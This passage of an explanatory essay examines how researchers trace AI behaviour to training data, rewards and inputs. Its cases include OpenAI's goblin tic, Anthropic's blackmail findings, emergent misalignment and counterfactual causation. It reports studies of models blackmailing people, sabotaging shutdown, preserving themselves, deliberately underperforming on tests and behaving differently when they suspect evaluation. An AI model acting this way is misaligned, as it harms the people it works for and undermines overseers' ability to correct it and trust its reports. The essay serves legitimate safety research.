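Influence functions removed more of the risky advice than the method based on similar activations did, but left twice as much misalignment. Evidently some examples of risky advice contribute more to misalignment than others, and a method can find many of these examples but miss the ones that contribute most.

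Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven habits were already present before their training began, as parts of an assistant character that almost any chat data would bring out. When they trained the model only on coding problems, it still became more inclined to give both sides of an argument and to lean liberal. Refusal didn't increase, which fits with it being the only habit they could filter out. Their experiment was small and used a form of training that takes little compute, so a full-scale version might give different results. If they are right, an example can bring out a habit without having taught it, and finding the examples that taught it requires searching the data from an earlier stage of training.

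### Dividing the credit

Even someone who could retrain a model as often as they liked might not be able to say how much each example contributed to its behaviour. For example, two stories, A and B, might both show a threatened AI resorting to blackmail. A model trained without either story might never blackmail anyone, while a model trained with A, B or both does so in 20 runs out of 100.

Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 20 test runs, and either of two training stories, A or B, is enough to cause all 20. If we remove only A, the count stays at 20, so A seems to have contributed nothing. The same is true of B, yet removing both would eliminate the blackmail. If we instead start with neither story and add one, that story gets credit for all 20 runs, so the two credits add up to 40. The same problem arises when a grease fire and a lightning strike would each have burned down a house.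 A training set of trillions of words must contain many such cases.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, offers a compromise. It adds the examples one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference that each one makes. Here A and B get 10 each. The method takes far too much computation for large datasets, since even 30 examples have over a billion possible subsets. The credit it assigns also depends on how we count examples. If B appears twice in the data, each of the three examples comes first in a third of the orders and gets about 6.7. A's credit drops from 10 to 6.7, although A hasn't changed and the model behaves exactly as before. If we count the two copies of B as a single example, A gets 10 again.

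The Shapley value is the only division of credit that satisfies a certain list of fairness conditions, but those conditions assume that the training examples are already defined. In real training text they aren't, since web pages quote and paraphrase each other, and developers cut documents into chunks of whatever length suits the hardware. Influence functions avoid this problem by treating each example's effect as separate and adding the effects up, but that assumption failed when we removed all thousand 6s.

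There is still a definite answer to how often the model would blackmail if it had trained on neither story, and the same is true for any other group of examples. Only the division of those 20 runs between the two stories depends on the choice of method. This is one reason to trace behaviour to rewards or whole categories of text instead of single examples.

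## Tracing behaviour to rewards and to kinds of training text

Testing the effect of a reward or a kind of text is easier than testing the effect of a single web page, because a developer can switch off one reward, or filter out every document on one subject, and train again. In 2026, OpenAI published an investigation that traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward, and Anthropic published one that traced Claude's blackmail to internet text about evil AIs. OpenAI's evidence is better, although the behaviour it explains is much less important.

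### Goblins in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors with GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked that a check of its verbal habits include them. The check showed that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These figures show roughly when the habit grew, but they don't identify the cause, because a launch changes many things at once.

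The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at which conversations they came from. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of these, "Nerdy", worked through an instruction that called for "playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

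(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion would have spread the word more evenly. That seems right, but the instruction alone might explain the concentration, since a playful writer could easily think of goblins. The instruction would not as easily explain why the word became more common with successive models, which is why OpenAI suspected training.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses, and training makes responses like the high-reward ones more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

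The 76.2% is a proportion of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was. Perhaps the responses with goblins were also more playful in other ways and scored higher for that. Training would have made mentions of goblins more common in either case, but the cause matters more when choosing a remedy. If the reward is for playfulness in general, training could produce some new catchphrase once the goblins are gone.

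OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, but the model also mentioned goblins without the instruction. Researchers tracked both kinds of response during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. In invented figures, they might have risen from 1 in 100 responses to 3 in 100 with the instruction, and from 1 in 8,000 to 3 in 8,000 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the instruction to those without it. A separate cause acting on both would produce the same pattern, but this is less likely because one reward stood out so clearly in the audit.

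The habit could then spread to later models, because developers reuse some of a model's responses as training examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example responses used to train GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### After the reward was gone

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. The withdrawal removed a trigger but didn't change the model's weights. For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

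GPT-5.5 therefore shows that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instruction. It doesn't show how much the reward and the model-written examples each contributed, and later models can't show this either, because OpenAI removed both. A cleaner test would compare two copies of a model trained identically except for the reward, but OpenAI reports no such test. Still, the comparisons rule out the most obvious alternatives, and the reward is a well-supported cause of the increase. It can't be the habit's only origin, because a reward can make a word more frequent only if the model already writes it sometimes.

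### What Anthropic claims about blackmail

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The post, quoted in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* (Vermes, 2026), added that post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) quoted the post accurately, but its headline left out "we believe" and its opening mentioned only fiction instead of internet text in general. In their technical account, Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction.

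Anthropic has some evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues ran a smaller version of the company's post-training, focused on the data meant to make the model safe. Misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, whereas it should have risen if training on this data had rewarded blackmail. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* found similar misbehaviour in models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which presumably use different rewards but pretrain on much of the same web text. Neither result rules out that the behaviour is a side effect of training for other skills, such as coding, which the smaller run largely left out.

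There is less evidence that pretraining text about evil AIs in particular was responsible. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 played an AI that could sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved considerably more when the AI had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model uses other expectations when it is less tied to the character it learned in post-training. But those expectations could come from thrillers about human criminals as well as from stories about AIs.

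### Training the blackmail away

Kutasov and colleagues then compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better. They averaged its rate of misbehaviour over three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
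| Similar scenarios, in which the assistant also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The plain scenarios had a surprisingly small effect, given that every example showed an assistant refusing an opportunity very similar to those in the tests. To get responses with more ethical reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to strongly oppose deception, and deleted the instructions before training.

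In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it. In one example, a power grid's security architect asks how far automated defences should act without human approval. Claude drafted each answer, then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without that revision, the rate was 19%, so the quality of the answers mattered much more than their subject.

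The advice also improved behaviour on a broader assessment. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

In separate experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories that showed good "mental health", for example in handling self-criticism, reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

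### Why a cure doesn't identify the cause

Stories about good AIs might reduce blackmail whatever originally caused it, just as aspirin can relieve a headache caused by dehydration. They might outweigh stories about evil AIs, as Anthropic suggests, or they might teach ethical reasoning, which is how Kutasov and colleagues explain why the advice worked. The advice worked with the least text, and it has no particular connection to fictional AIs.

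These experiments support the claim that a gap in safety training helped cause the blackmail, since filling the gap made blackmail rarer. They don't show what shaped the model's behaviour where that training was missing. To test whether it was the pretraining text about evil AIs, researchers would have to remove that text and retrain the model, which none of these experiments did.

### Pretraining with and without text about AI

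Before Anthropic's investigation, people already suspected that such text affects models. In March 2025, TurnTrout (2025) suggested an early version of this idea in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, which is that models learn from people's predictions of AI misbehaviour to misbehave in the predicted ways.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest controlled test. The team pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most of the text about AI, replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

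They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Some questions resembled the synthetic documents, while the researchers had kept others out of the process that generated them:

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, questions like the documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
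| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The experiment in the second row is the closest to the one missing from Anthropic's work. Its result suggests that ordinary text about AI makes misaligned choices more common. But the filter removed neutral and favourable text about AI as well as stories about evil machines. Tice and colleagues also point out that the filtered model probably knew little about the considerations that make a misaligned action tempting.

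Adding documents about misbehaving AIs had little effect. The score rose from 45% to 51%, but a model choosing at random would score 50%, so the rise could partly reflect less definite preferences. The score did not rise on the held-out questions. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, which carried over to those questions. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so the researchers couldn't repeat it with different random starting points to measure chance variation.

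In *Alignment Pretraining*, all four models then received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on more text about misbehaving AIs also made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. However, the paper's online summary reports that later training on harmless material moved models' rates of misaligned choices back towards their levels before post-training.

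OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same kind of documents under conditions closer to commercial training. Researchers took a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained copies of it on 230,000 documents about either well-behaved or misbehaving AIs. They then trained the copies to reason about mathematics and code, but gave them no safety training. On multiple-choice questions, the copies differed in the expected direction, but by less than in the earlier study. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

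The blackmail result was stranger, because training on extra accounts of misbehaving AIs made blackmail less common than in a model trained on neither set of documents. Documents about well-behaved AIs reduced it more. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind make alignment more salient to the model. The comparison model had already been trained on the internet's stories about evil AIs, so the result doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, but it shows that one can't predict a text's effect from its theme alone.

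The forecasting group AI Futures Project doubts that self-fulfilling misalignment is a major influence in practice. In one experiment, documents made a model more prone to reward hacking, but the group argues that fine-tuning made those documents unusually salient. Even simple post-training then sharply reduced the tendency. This argument is weaker for blackmail, since Anthropic's explanation is that post-training had not covered that kind of situation.

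### Choosing among characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) builds on the idea that a chatbot is playing a part, and offers a hypothesis about how such text might affect its behaviour. On this account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or "personas", including real people and fictional robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The model also learns that the Assistant is an AI, so it draws on how AIs behave in its pretraining data, which includes many fictional AIs that are bad role models.

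As evidence, Marks and colleagues wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which were about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Post-training seems unlikely to have encouraged that particular goal. But the opening words supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the result is better evidence of where the details the model adds come from than of how it behaves by default.

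The hypothesis could also explain emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 by training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code (recounted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

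On the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. We can express this with Bayes's rule:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

Suppose there are only three possible characters, with these invented probabilities:

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of writing each insecure example | Probability after 1 example | Probability after 5 examples |
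|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 90% | 1% | 20% | about 0% |
| Careless | 9% | 30% | 60% | 4% |
| Malicious | 1% | 90% | 20% | 96% |

The malicious character starts as the least likely but soon dominates because it writes insecure code most consistently. If a teacher had asked for the code, an honest character would be just as likely to write it, and the examples would be weak evidence of character.

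Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. The training did not have this effect when the instructions explicitly asked Claude to cheat.

A critic in the online discussion of *The persona selection model* objected that the hypothesis could also have explained the opposite result. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better, so a model that stayed harmless could have fit the hypothesis too. One reply was that the vulnerabilities in these examples have no apparent reason, which looks malicious. The critic disagreed, because ordinary programmers make such mistakes every day.

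The dispute is mostly about the table's third column. If careless people would write these examples as consistently as malicious ones, the malicious character would never overtake the careless one. The critic found it harder to explain away another case, where a model trained to use archaic bird names said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the 19th century. The critic's request for advance predictions still seems reasonable.

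The hypothesis has trouble explaining why the goblins spread. The Nerdy instruction asked for playfulness, so playful responses to it should have revealed little about the Assistant's character elsewhere, just as requested cheating did. A defender could answer that the instruction never asked for goblins in particular, so they were still evidence of the Assistant's taste.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is and whether it will stay accurate as post-training grows. In the same discussion, another commenter predicted that heavy reinforcement learning would gradually distort the Assistant until it no longer resembled any character from pretraining.

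### Internal features behind emergent misalignment

If training selects an existing character, researchers should find traces of that character in the model's activations before the harmful training. Marks and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active in misaligned versions of the model. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it could increase or reduce misalignment.

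*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this to four open models. One feature in Gemma 3 27B responded to attempts to talk an assistant into an "evil" mode. Adding it to a well-behaved version of the model made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on subtly harmful advice. Steering against a different feature reduced misalignment in Gemma 2 9B to about 1%. Randomly chosen features almost never caused coherent misalignment.

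They then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. Common themes were villains, domination and harmful acts, none of which is specific to AI. If similar features contribute to blackmail, stories about human villains may matter as much as stories about machines.

Training on these documents didn't reliably produce misalignment, even when they were lightly edited into answers to questions. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. But when Gemma 3 was trained on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the documents as inspiration, up to 10.4% of its answers were misaligned and it stayed mostly coherent. When GPT-4o-mini started from random documents instead, the rate was 4.0% under the same conditions. So the villainous content contributed to the misalignment, and so did either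 the format or the model-written phrasing. Vetter and colleagues also caution that a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it in pretraining.

Nadaf looked for directions in Qwen2.5-14B that represent what kind of person is speaking. Nadaf gave the model identical responses, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and compared the activations. Removing these directions throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the speaker directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

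The removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked learning from the training data altogether, not just the spread of the bad behaviour to other situations. Because Nadaf started with a model that had already been post-trained, the results don't show that the directions came from pretraining.

### Other explanations of emergent misalignment

Nadaf contrasts the idea that training reveals a character with an "accumulation" account, on which effects on unrelated behaviour are a by-product of optimisation, because some weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour. The two accounts can be compared by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects. If the data is evidence about a character, bad advice on four subjects should be stronger evidence of general badness than the same amount on one. Nadaf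 found that spreading the data increased misalignment by more than combining separately trained changes could explain.

Another of Nadaf's results fits the character account less well. After training on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose. This reverses the original finding, though the rates are low and come from one fairly small model.

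*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that models become broadly misaligned because the training procedure finds that solution more easily than a narrow one. A model has to learn an exception to give bad advice only about medicine, but not to give bad advice about everything. This argument and the persona selection model could both be true, since a ready-made malicious character might be what makes the broad solution easy to find. *Knowingly Wrong* also suggests that training a model against its own beliefs could be the cause. If so, training on wrong answers that a model already believes should cause less misalignment than training on answers it knows are wrong.

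*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training may also degrade the model's whole repertoire of characters. One can test for this by asking the model to play many different people. Its kind nurse and its villain should become harder to tell apart if the repertoire has degraded, whereas the model should still be able to play the nurse convincingly if training has only selected a malicious Assistant.

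Whichever explanation is right, emergent misalignment makes it plausible that training for other skills contributed to Claude's blackmail. Anthropic's experiment showed that learning to cheat on coding tasks can make a model sabotage safety research. To test whether it can also lead to blackmail, researchers could give two copies of a pretrained model the same full post-training, except that only one copy could earn rewards by cheating, and then give both access to the same inbox.

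## Inputs and surroundings as causes of a particular action

An email assistant might run for months with the same weights and write only one threat. Training may explain why it could write a threat, but something about that occasion triggered this one. Researchers can look for the trigger by editing the inbox and rerunning the assistant. This becomes difficult when several inputs would each have been enough to trigger the threat, or when the same inbox leads to different actions on different runs.

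### What can set an action off

Most triggers reach the model as text in its input:

- *Instructions* come from the developer, the company that runs the agent, or a user.
- *Documents* include emails, web pages and files. The replacement notice in the blackmail test is an example.
- *Tool results* tell the agent what its checks and actions have turned up. In one scenario that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, describe, a research assistant learns from a tool that stopping for a security update would mean permanent deletion, and it keeps running.
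- *Stored memory* carries information over from earlier sessions. A coding agent that was supposed to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory held a free clinic's only copy of some notes.
- *Other agents* can matter even if they send no messages. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models more often when they knew that those models existed.

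The random draw that selects each token is another trigger. It carries no information about the agent's surroundings, but an early draw can affect everything that follows.

### Two instructions, either of which was enough

A common test for the cause of a single event is whether the event would have happened *but for* the supposed cause. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that stops while pedestrians cross the road. If they hadn't been crossing, the car wouldn't have stopped, so their crossing caused it to stop.

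The but-for test fails when an action has two sufficient causes, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose an assistant has a standing instruction to copy the legal department into every email to a client. A manager has also told it, in a note, to copy the legal department into every email about a certain contract. When the assistant emails a client about that contract, it copies in the legal department. It would have done so if either instruction had been missing, because the other was enough. By the but-for test, neither instruction caused the action.

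Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" to deal with such cases. The idea is to apply the but-for test after changing some of the other circumstances. Roughly, C is an actual cause of E if:

1. C and E both happened;
2. under some setting of the other circumstances, E happens with C but not without it;
3. C contains nothing unnecessary.

Further restrictions on the second condition prevent it from counting changes that would create a new connection between C and E.

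Let A be 1 if the standing instruction is present and 0 if it isn't, let B be the same for the note, and let L be 1 if the assistant copies in the legal department and 0 if it doesn't. Then L = max(A, B), and in this case all three are 1. If we set B to 0, then L = A, so the standing instruction is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, so is the note.

In 2015 Halpern proposed a stricter version, in which one may hold other circumstances fixed only at their actual values. B must then either stay at 1 or change along with A, so the two instructions together are the cause, and each is only part of it. This version suits someone who wants to change the assistant's behaviour, because they would have to remove both instructions.

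Holding circumstances fixed also helps when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose two managers ask for the same report, and the assistant sends it in response to the first request and skips the second. Without the first request, it would have sent the report in response to the second, so the first request fails the but-for test. But if we hold fixed that the assistant skipped the second request and take away the first, it sends no report, so the first request was the cause.

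An agent's log would show which request it answered, but not how the assistant used the two instructions about the legal department, since both could affect the same activations at once. Researchers would have to intervene on the activations to find out whether one instruction alone produced the behaviour.

### The same random draw or a new one

Halpern and Pearl's definition applies to causal models in which the circumstances determine the outcome. A language model's input determines only the probability of each output, so it is harder to say what the model would have written if the input had been different.

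Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to delete an old file, and it can answer only "Yes" or "No". These are invented probabilities for two wordings of the question:

| Prompt | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 70% |
| Reworded | 60% | 40% |

The user sent the original prompt and the assistant answered "Yes". Would it have said the same to the reworded one?

One approach is to keep the random draw the same for both prompts. Suppose the software draws a number u between 0 and 1, and the assistant says "Yes" if u is below the probability of "Yes". It said "Yes" to the original prompt, so u was below 0.3. The probability of "Yes" for the reworded prompt is 0.6, so with the same u the assistant would certainly have said "Yes" again. In 2025 two groups, Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues, proposed a more elaborate version for whole vocabularies, the Gumbel-max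 method. It adds separate random noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. In this two-word example, it gives the same answer.

However, the answer depends on how the software turns u into a word. For the reworded prompt, it could output "Yes" whenever u is above 0.4, which also happens 60% of the time. With u below 0.3, the assistant would then certainly have said "No". *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2026) uses a similar example to show that the probabilities alone don't determine whether the assistant's answer would have changed. Depending on the rule, the chance of a different answer can be anything from 0 to 1.

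One could try to find out which rule the software uses, but Beckers objects that the answer would then depend on irrelevant details. If the software takes its random numbers from the clock, the assistant might have said one thing on Tuesday and another on Wednesday. The sampling code of most popular commercial models is also private. The Gumbel-max method avoids these problems by replacing the sampling procedure, but Beckers thinks it is then unclear which system the answer is about.

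He proposes treating each draw as truly random. We then can't infer anything about the draw for a different prompt from the original result, so we can just run the model on the reworded prompt. The chance of "Yes" is 60%, and anyone who can use the model can estimate it.

Fixing the noise still has uses, such as comparing several models with fewer runs. But it favours answers close to the actual one. Beckers thinks this is wrong for explanation, where one looks for a small change to the prompt that makes a large difference to the output. If someone wants close answers, his framework can exclude any word whose probability grew by a smaller factor than the actual word's. In the example, the probability of "Yes" doubled and that of "No" fell, so only "Yes" remains. In one of his three-word examples, this rule excludes none of the possible words, but the Gumbel-max method still changes the probabilities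 of two words from 40% and 60% to 35% and 65%.

How far we can attribute a single threat to the replacement notice depends on the approach. In the invented figures for the blackmail test, the blackmail rate was 30% with the notice and 5% without it. Suppose a run with the notice ended in blackmail. If we make a new draw without the notice, there is a 95% chance that no threat occurs. If we instead keep the original draw u, which must have been below 0.30, the chance is 1 − 0.05/0.30, or about 83%.

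Beckers's approach can also mislead. Suppose a model picks 7 from the numbers 1 to 1,000, each of which is equally likely with or without a certain comma in the prompt. If we remove the comma and run the model again, there is a 99.9% chance of a different number, which makes the comma look like a cause of the 7. But the chance is the same if we keep the comma. For sampled text, it seems safest to compare the output's probability under the two prompts, which here is 0.1% for both.

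### Restarting in the middle of a run

Researchers can also rerun a model from partway through its reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with the blackmail scenario and four reasoning models. For each model, they collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail, then regenerated the text 100 times from each sentence of the reasoning. A model often returns to an idea after someone removes it, so they also measured how many attempts it took to remove it permanently.

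Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were the easiest to remove, usually in one to four attempts. Removing them had almost no effect on what the model finally did. Sentences that proposed a plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were closer to rationalisations than to causes.

This is evidence about the sentences, not the emails. The replacement notice could make a model more likely both to write about survival and to blackmail someone, even if the writing doesn't affect the blackmail.

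### The threat and the conflict of goals

*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that blackmail rates in Anthropic's 2025 study were 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates don't show what the models were responding to, because the scenarios could include a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's plans, or both.

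To test the threat alone, Anthropic removed the assigned goal and wrote in the emails that the new system would have exactly the same priorities. Most models still used blackmail. Zhang and colleagues report that in a different scenario from the same study, a conflict of goals alone was enough to make models leak confidential documents.

An earlier test of Claude Opus 4 also suggests that blackmail didn't require a conflict. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* reported that the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. It attempted blackmail more often when the emails implied that the replacement didn't share them.

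If either the threat or the conflict can be enough to cause misbehaviour, misbehaviour in a scenario with both may be overdetermined. Removing only one might then change little because the other remains. Researchers therefore need to compare four versions of the same scenario, with both pressures, with each one alone and with neither. The version with neither shows how much of the misbehaviour has some other cause.

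Changing the emails also doesn't guarantee a matching change in what the model represents. When the emails said that the new system had the same priorities, some models wrote that nobody could verify this. The conflict that the experimenters had removed from the scenario was still present in these models' reasoning.

### Shut down before the task was finished

A related dispute concerns models that interfered with their own shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown, sometimes even when they had been instructed to allow it.

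This looks like self-protection, but a model that shuts down can't finish its problems. It might therefore keep itself running only for the sake of the task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated this by changing the instructions in a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version:

| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
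| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that complying takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that someone will wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the problems are finished | 100% |

Any response other than immediately asking for the next problem counted as a failure to comply, so a 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The clearest instructions also eliminated interference by OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each.

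In the last row, the model stopped resisting once it had finished the task and staying on no longer helped with it. A strong desire to survive for its own sake should have produced some resistance there too.

Palisade also tried stronger instructions. Zhang and colleagues report that these reduced sabotage for most models but didn't eliminate it. Telling models that they would never run again made sabotage modestly more common among those that already did it. In the DeepMind researchers' own test, Palisade's wording worked less well than theirs, so the exact wording matters.

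The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to unfinished tasks. The results with the clearer wording show that much of the resistance in these tests would not have occurred without uncertainty about which instruction took priority. The models may still have had a preference for staying on, because a clear instruction could outweigh a weak preference.

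### Eight pressures, one at a time

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 models in 142 scenarios. In each scenario, a simulated person leaves the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown or give up access to a system. They define self-preservation as behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the agent's reason. It occurred in 26.4% of runs overall, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

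In twelve of the scenarios, the researchers lowered eight pressures one at a time. One pressure was how much the agent stood to lose. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which self-preservation blocked the intended outcome fell from 24% to 12%. Runs in which the agent cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, but those in which it cited its task stayed at 12%. Other changes reduced the runs that cited the task instead. For example, when the work was less likely to fail without the agent, these fell to about 6%, while runs that cited the agent's own fate didn't change.

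The shutdown dispute may not have a single answer, because some self-preservation seems to depend on what will happen to the agent and some on what will happen to its work. Pairs of scenarios that differed only in who or what would be affected support this. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. But when a proposed cost cut would remove an ordinary tool instead of the agent, agents resisted at least as often (64%, against 51% when it would remove the agent), and none of them cited their own fate.

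The effects also varied between models. Lowering the stakes reduced outcome-blocking self-preservation by 39 percentage points in Claude Haiku 5.5, but in Gemini 3.1 Pro, lowering any one of the eight pressures made almost no difference. Perhaps none of these pressures affects that model's behaviour, or perhaps the behaviour is overdetermined and the remaining seven pressures are enough to produce it. Lowering several at once could show which explanation is right.

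### Taking the situation for a test

Another possible cause is the model's suspicion that someone is testing it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. This comparison sorts runs by what the model wrote, so it doesn't show that the suspicion caused the lower rate. The model might have been more likely to mention a test in runs where it was already likely to refuse.

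Interventions give better evidence. When researchers removed the directions for "fake" and "fictional" from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, the model blackmailed more often. The emails in its inbox hadn't changed, so how the model responds to an email depends partly on how it represents its situation.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In 33% of the shutdown-test runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. When the model was instructed in advance to comply, there were fewer failures, but 89% of them included such reasoning. A model that treats the message as a puzzle has a reason to look for a way round it, so the effect of suspicion may depend on how the model interprets the test's purpose.

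In other cases, suspicion seems to have little effect. When Zhang and colleagues told agents that they were in an evaluation, the rate of self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%. Two of the three models whose reasoning the researchers had saved called almost every scenario a test and still showed self-preservation.

Newer models raise the possibility that they are being tested so often that experiments are becoming harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, 1,000 runs would include only about 40 in which the model didn't consider this, leaving few for comparison. The 96% also doesn't show how often the possibility affected what the model did, since a model can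 consider a possibility without believing it.

### Why a car changed lanes

The same methods can explain the behaviour of systems that aren't language models. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) built AXIS, a system to explain the decisions of simulated self-driving cars. A planning program drives the cars, and a separate language model investigates their decisions by running altered versions of the scene in a simulator. It can add or remove a vehicle, change what a vehicle does, or look up what a vehicle was doing at a given moment.

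In one scene, a car moves into the left lane after another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows down to turn. A user asks why the car changed lanes, and AXIS investigates:

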